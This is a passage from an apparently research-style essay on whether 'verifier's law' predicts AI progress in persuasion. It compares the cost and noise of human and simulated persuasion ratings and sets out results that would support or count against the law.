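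### Results that only move persuasion on the scale

Some surprising results would change how persuasion is classified without counting against verifier's law. The most likely is a simulated persuadee that is inexpensive to run and reacts as people do. That would make persuasion easy to verify, and the law would predict fast progress from then on.

To stop defenders from moving persuasion only after they have seen how fast it improves, they need a way to place it that does not depend on its growth rate. One option is the cost of a verdict divided by J², where J is again the gap between how often the check accepts better replies and how often it accepts worse ones. Dividing by J² allows for the extra attempts that a noisy check requires. For a single rating by a real person, this gives

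£2.80 / 0.04² = £1,750

If a simulated persuadee cost a tenth of a penny per verdict and had a J of 0.1, the figure would be 10 pence, or 17,500 times lower. In the simple model of diminishing returns used earlier, a developer with the same budget would gain as much from simulated verdicts as from 4.2 tenfold increases in human data.

This figure covers only cost and random error, so researchers would also have to show that the simulation has no serious systematic error. They could have it predict which of two replies is more persuasive, over many pairs, and test its predictions on real people. If it passes and training on it produces a very persuasive model, persuasion has become more verifiable and the result is consistent with the law. If it fails but training on it still works as well as training on real outcomes, the result is evidence against the law, just as success with shuffled data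 would be.

Persuasion could also become harder to verify. If AI agents start to fill in online surveys in large numbers, or if participants learn to give chatbots the answers that seem expected, ratings will reflect people's attitudes less accurately. The law would then predict slower progress on lasting attitude change.

A forecaster who moves persuasion to a different place on the verifiability scale must also predict a new rate of improvement. Moving it would not rescue the forecast if developers trained on a valid, easy-to-run check for a year or two and models became no more persuasive, despite evidence that people could be persuaded further. That result would mean verifier's law had failed for this task.
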